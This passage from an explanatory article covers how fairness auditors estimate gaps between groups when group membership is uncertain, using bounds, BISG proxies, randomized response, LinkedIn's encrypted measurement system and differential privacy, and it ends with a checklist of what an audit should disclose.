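An auditor who cannot justify any of these assumptions may still be able to calculate the smallest and largest true gaps that fit the data. At bank A, the auditor sees acceptance rates of 54% in the north and 46% in the south. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the north has 700 applicants from group 1 and 300 from group 2, and the bank accepted 540 of them. Group 1 could have received anywhere from 240 to all 540 of those acceptances. Combining this range with the same calculation for the south shows that the true gap could be anything from 68 points in favour of group 1 to 52 points in favour of group 2.

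Such a wide range is correct but not very useful. A more informative proxy narrows it considerably. If 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 lived in the north, and bank A still accepted 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, the possible gaps would run from 8 to 28 points. The auditor could then be confident that the bank accepts group 1 more often.

Mild assumptions can also help. If the auditor has good reason to think that group 1 is not at a disadvantage within either area, the probability-weighted figure is a minimum for the true gap. At bank A, the auditor could report a gap of at least 3.2 points. At bank C, the minimum would be −4.8 points, so the auditor still couldn't tell which group the bank favours.

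A sample of people who have revealed their true group is even more useful, if it is representative. Mozannar and colleagues show that some biases in the sample are harmless. When measuring equalized odds, the auditor can use a sample in which one group or unqualified people respond less often, because the auditor calculates a separate acceptance rate for each combination of group and label. But the estimate will be wrong if qualified members of a group are more willing to respond when the classifier accepts them.

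LinkedIn had a sample of this kind, its members' self-reports, and tried to adjust it statistically for who had responded. Osoba and colleagues write that the adjusted estimates got the direction of the gap right, but that its size was hard to estimate accurately. LinkedIn chose to combine the sample with BISG instead.

### How LinkedIn measures gaps in practice

The system that Osoba and colleagues described in June 2026 requires two LinkedIn teams to cooperate without sharing their data. The responsible AI team holds the race estimates, and a product team holds the results of the ranking system under test. Both teams encrypt members' identities so that they can match records without reading the names. The product team also encrypts its results with a method that allows the encrypted values to be added together and multiplied by known numbers. The responsible AI team can therefore calculate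 weighted totals for each racial group without seeing anyone's results, and the product team decrypts only the totals.

Before this, the responsible AI team combines the randomized self-reports with the BISG estimates and slightly lowers any probability above 82.5%, so that nobody can identify the self-reports by their near-certain probabilities. The published protocol has no step that undoes the randomized response. With an epsilon of 4.5 and so few members self-reporting, this omission probably matters much less than errors in the BISG estimates.

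LinkedIn used the system to check two rankings. In the first, which ranks members, Osoba and colleagues compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant sign of unfair placement in the top six positions. In the second, which ranks items to recommend to members, they found no significant difference in the quality of recommendations between six racial groups.

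They also ran the whole procedure on artificial data with known answers, and the results were correct to within 0.0003. This shows that the encrypted arithmetic works, but not that the race estimates are accurate.

The two findings of low bias are weaker than they sound. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members whose race is hard to infer from their surname and address pull measured gaps towards zero, as happened at bank A. Their confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in the race estimates. They also count a difference as significant only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. This test is strict because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

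In another example, the system estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior jobs, a gap of 1.4 points. An earlier analysis of self-reports alone had found a similar gap of 1.2 points but much higher rates, 34.6% and 33.4%. Osoba and colleagues attribute the difference in rates to differences between members who report their race and members in general.

### Adding noise to the answer

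An organisation that already holds the true attribute can protect people with much less loss of accuracy by adding noise to the results of the audit. For the bank with 10,000 applicants, half from each group, the audit needs only four counts, the numbers of people accepted and refused in each group. Adding or removing one person changes one of these counts by 1, so at epsilon = 1 a standard form of central differential privacy typically adds noise of one or two people to each count. This noise changes the gap by about 0.03 points, whereas the standard error after correcting for randomized response is 2.2 points.

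The disadvantage is that someone has to hold the true records, or the organisation has to do the counting under encryption. Each audit reveals a little more about those records, so the organisation must limit how many audits it publishes or add more noise to each.

According to Osoba and colleagues, Meta's Variance Reduction System, which addresses fairness in ad delivery, combines BISG with noise added to the totals and relies on outside organisations for part of the process. They argue that LinkedIn's approach gives a stronger guarantee because it protects each self-reported record before anyone combines it with other data.

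### What an audit needs to disclose

Without further details, a reported gap of 9.2 points could mean very different things. The true gap is 9.2 points if the records are accurate, 20 points if the organisation used randomized response at epsilon = 1 with two equal groups, and 48 points if one of those groups makes up only a tenth of the applicants. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know:

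- how the auditor determined people's groups, for example from self-reports, randomized response or surnames and addresses;
- the probability of a wrong record in each group, and whether the auditor knows it or estimated it;
- whether the figure is the measured gap or a corrected one, and which formula the auditor used;
- how many people are on record in each group, and the estimated true size of each;
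- a margin of error that allows for the noise and for any errors in estimating groups;
- whether the classifier itself uses the noisy column, because the simple correction then fails;
- for estimated groups, any evidence on whether the errors are related to the decisions, such as a comparison with people whose true group is known;
- whom the audit left out. LinkedIn's, for instance, exclude members outside the US and residents of some US states with stricter privacy laws.
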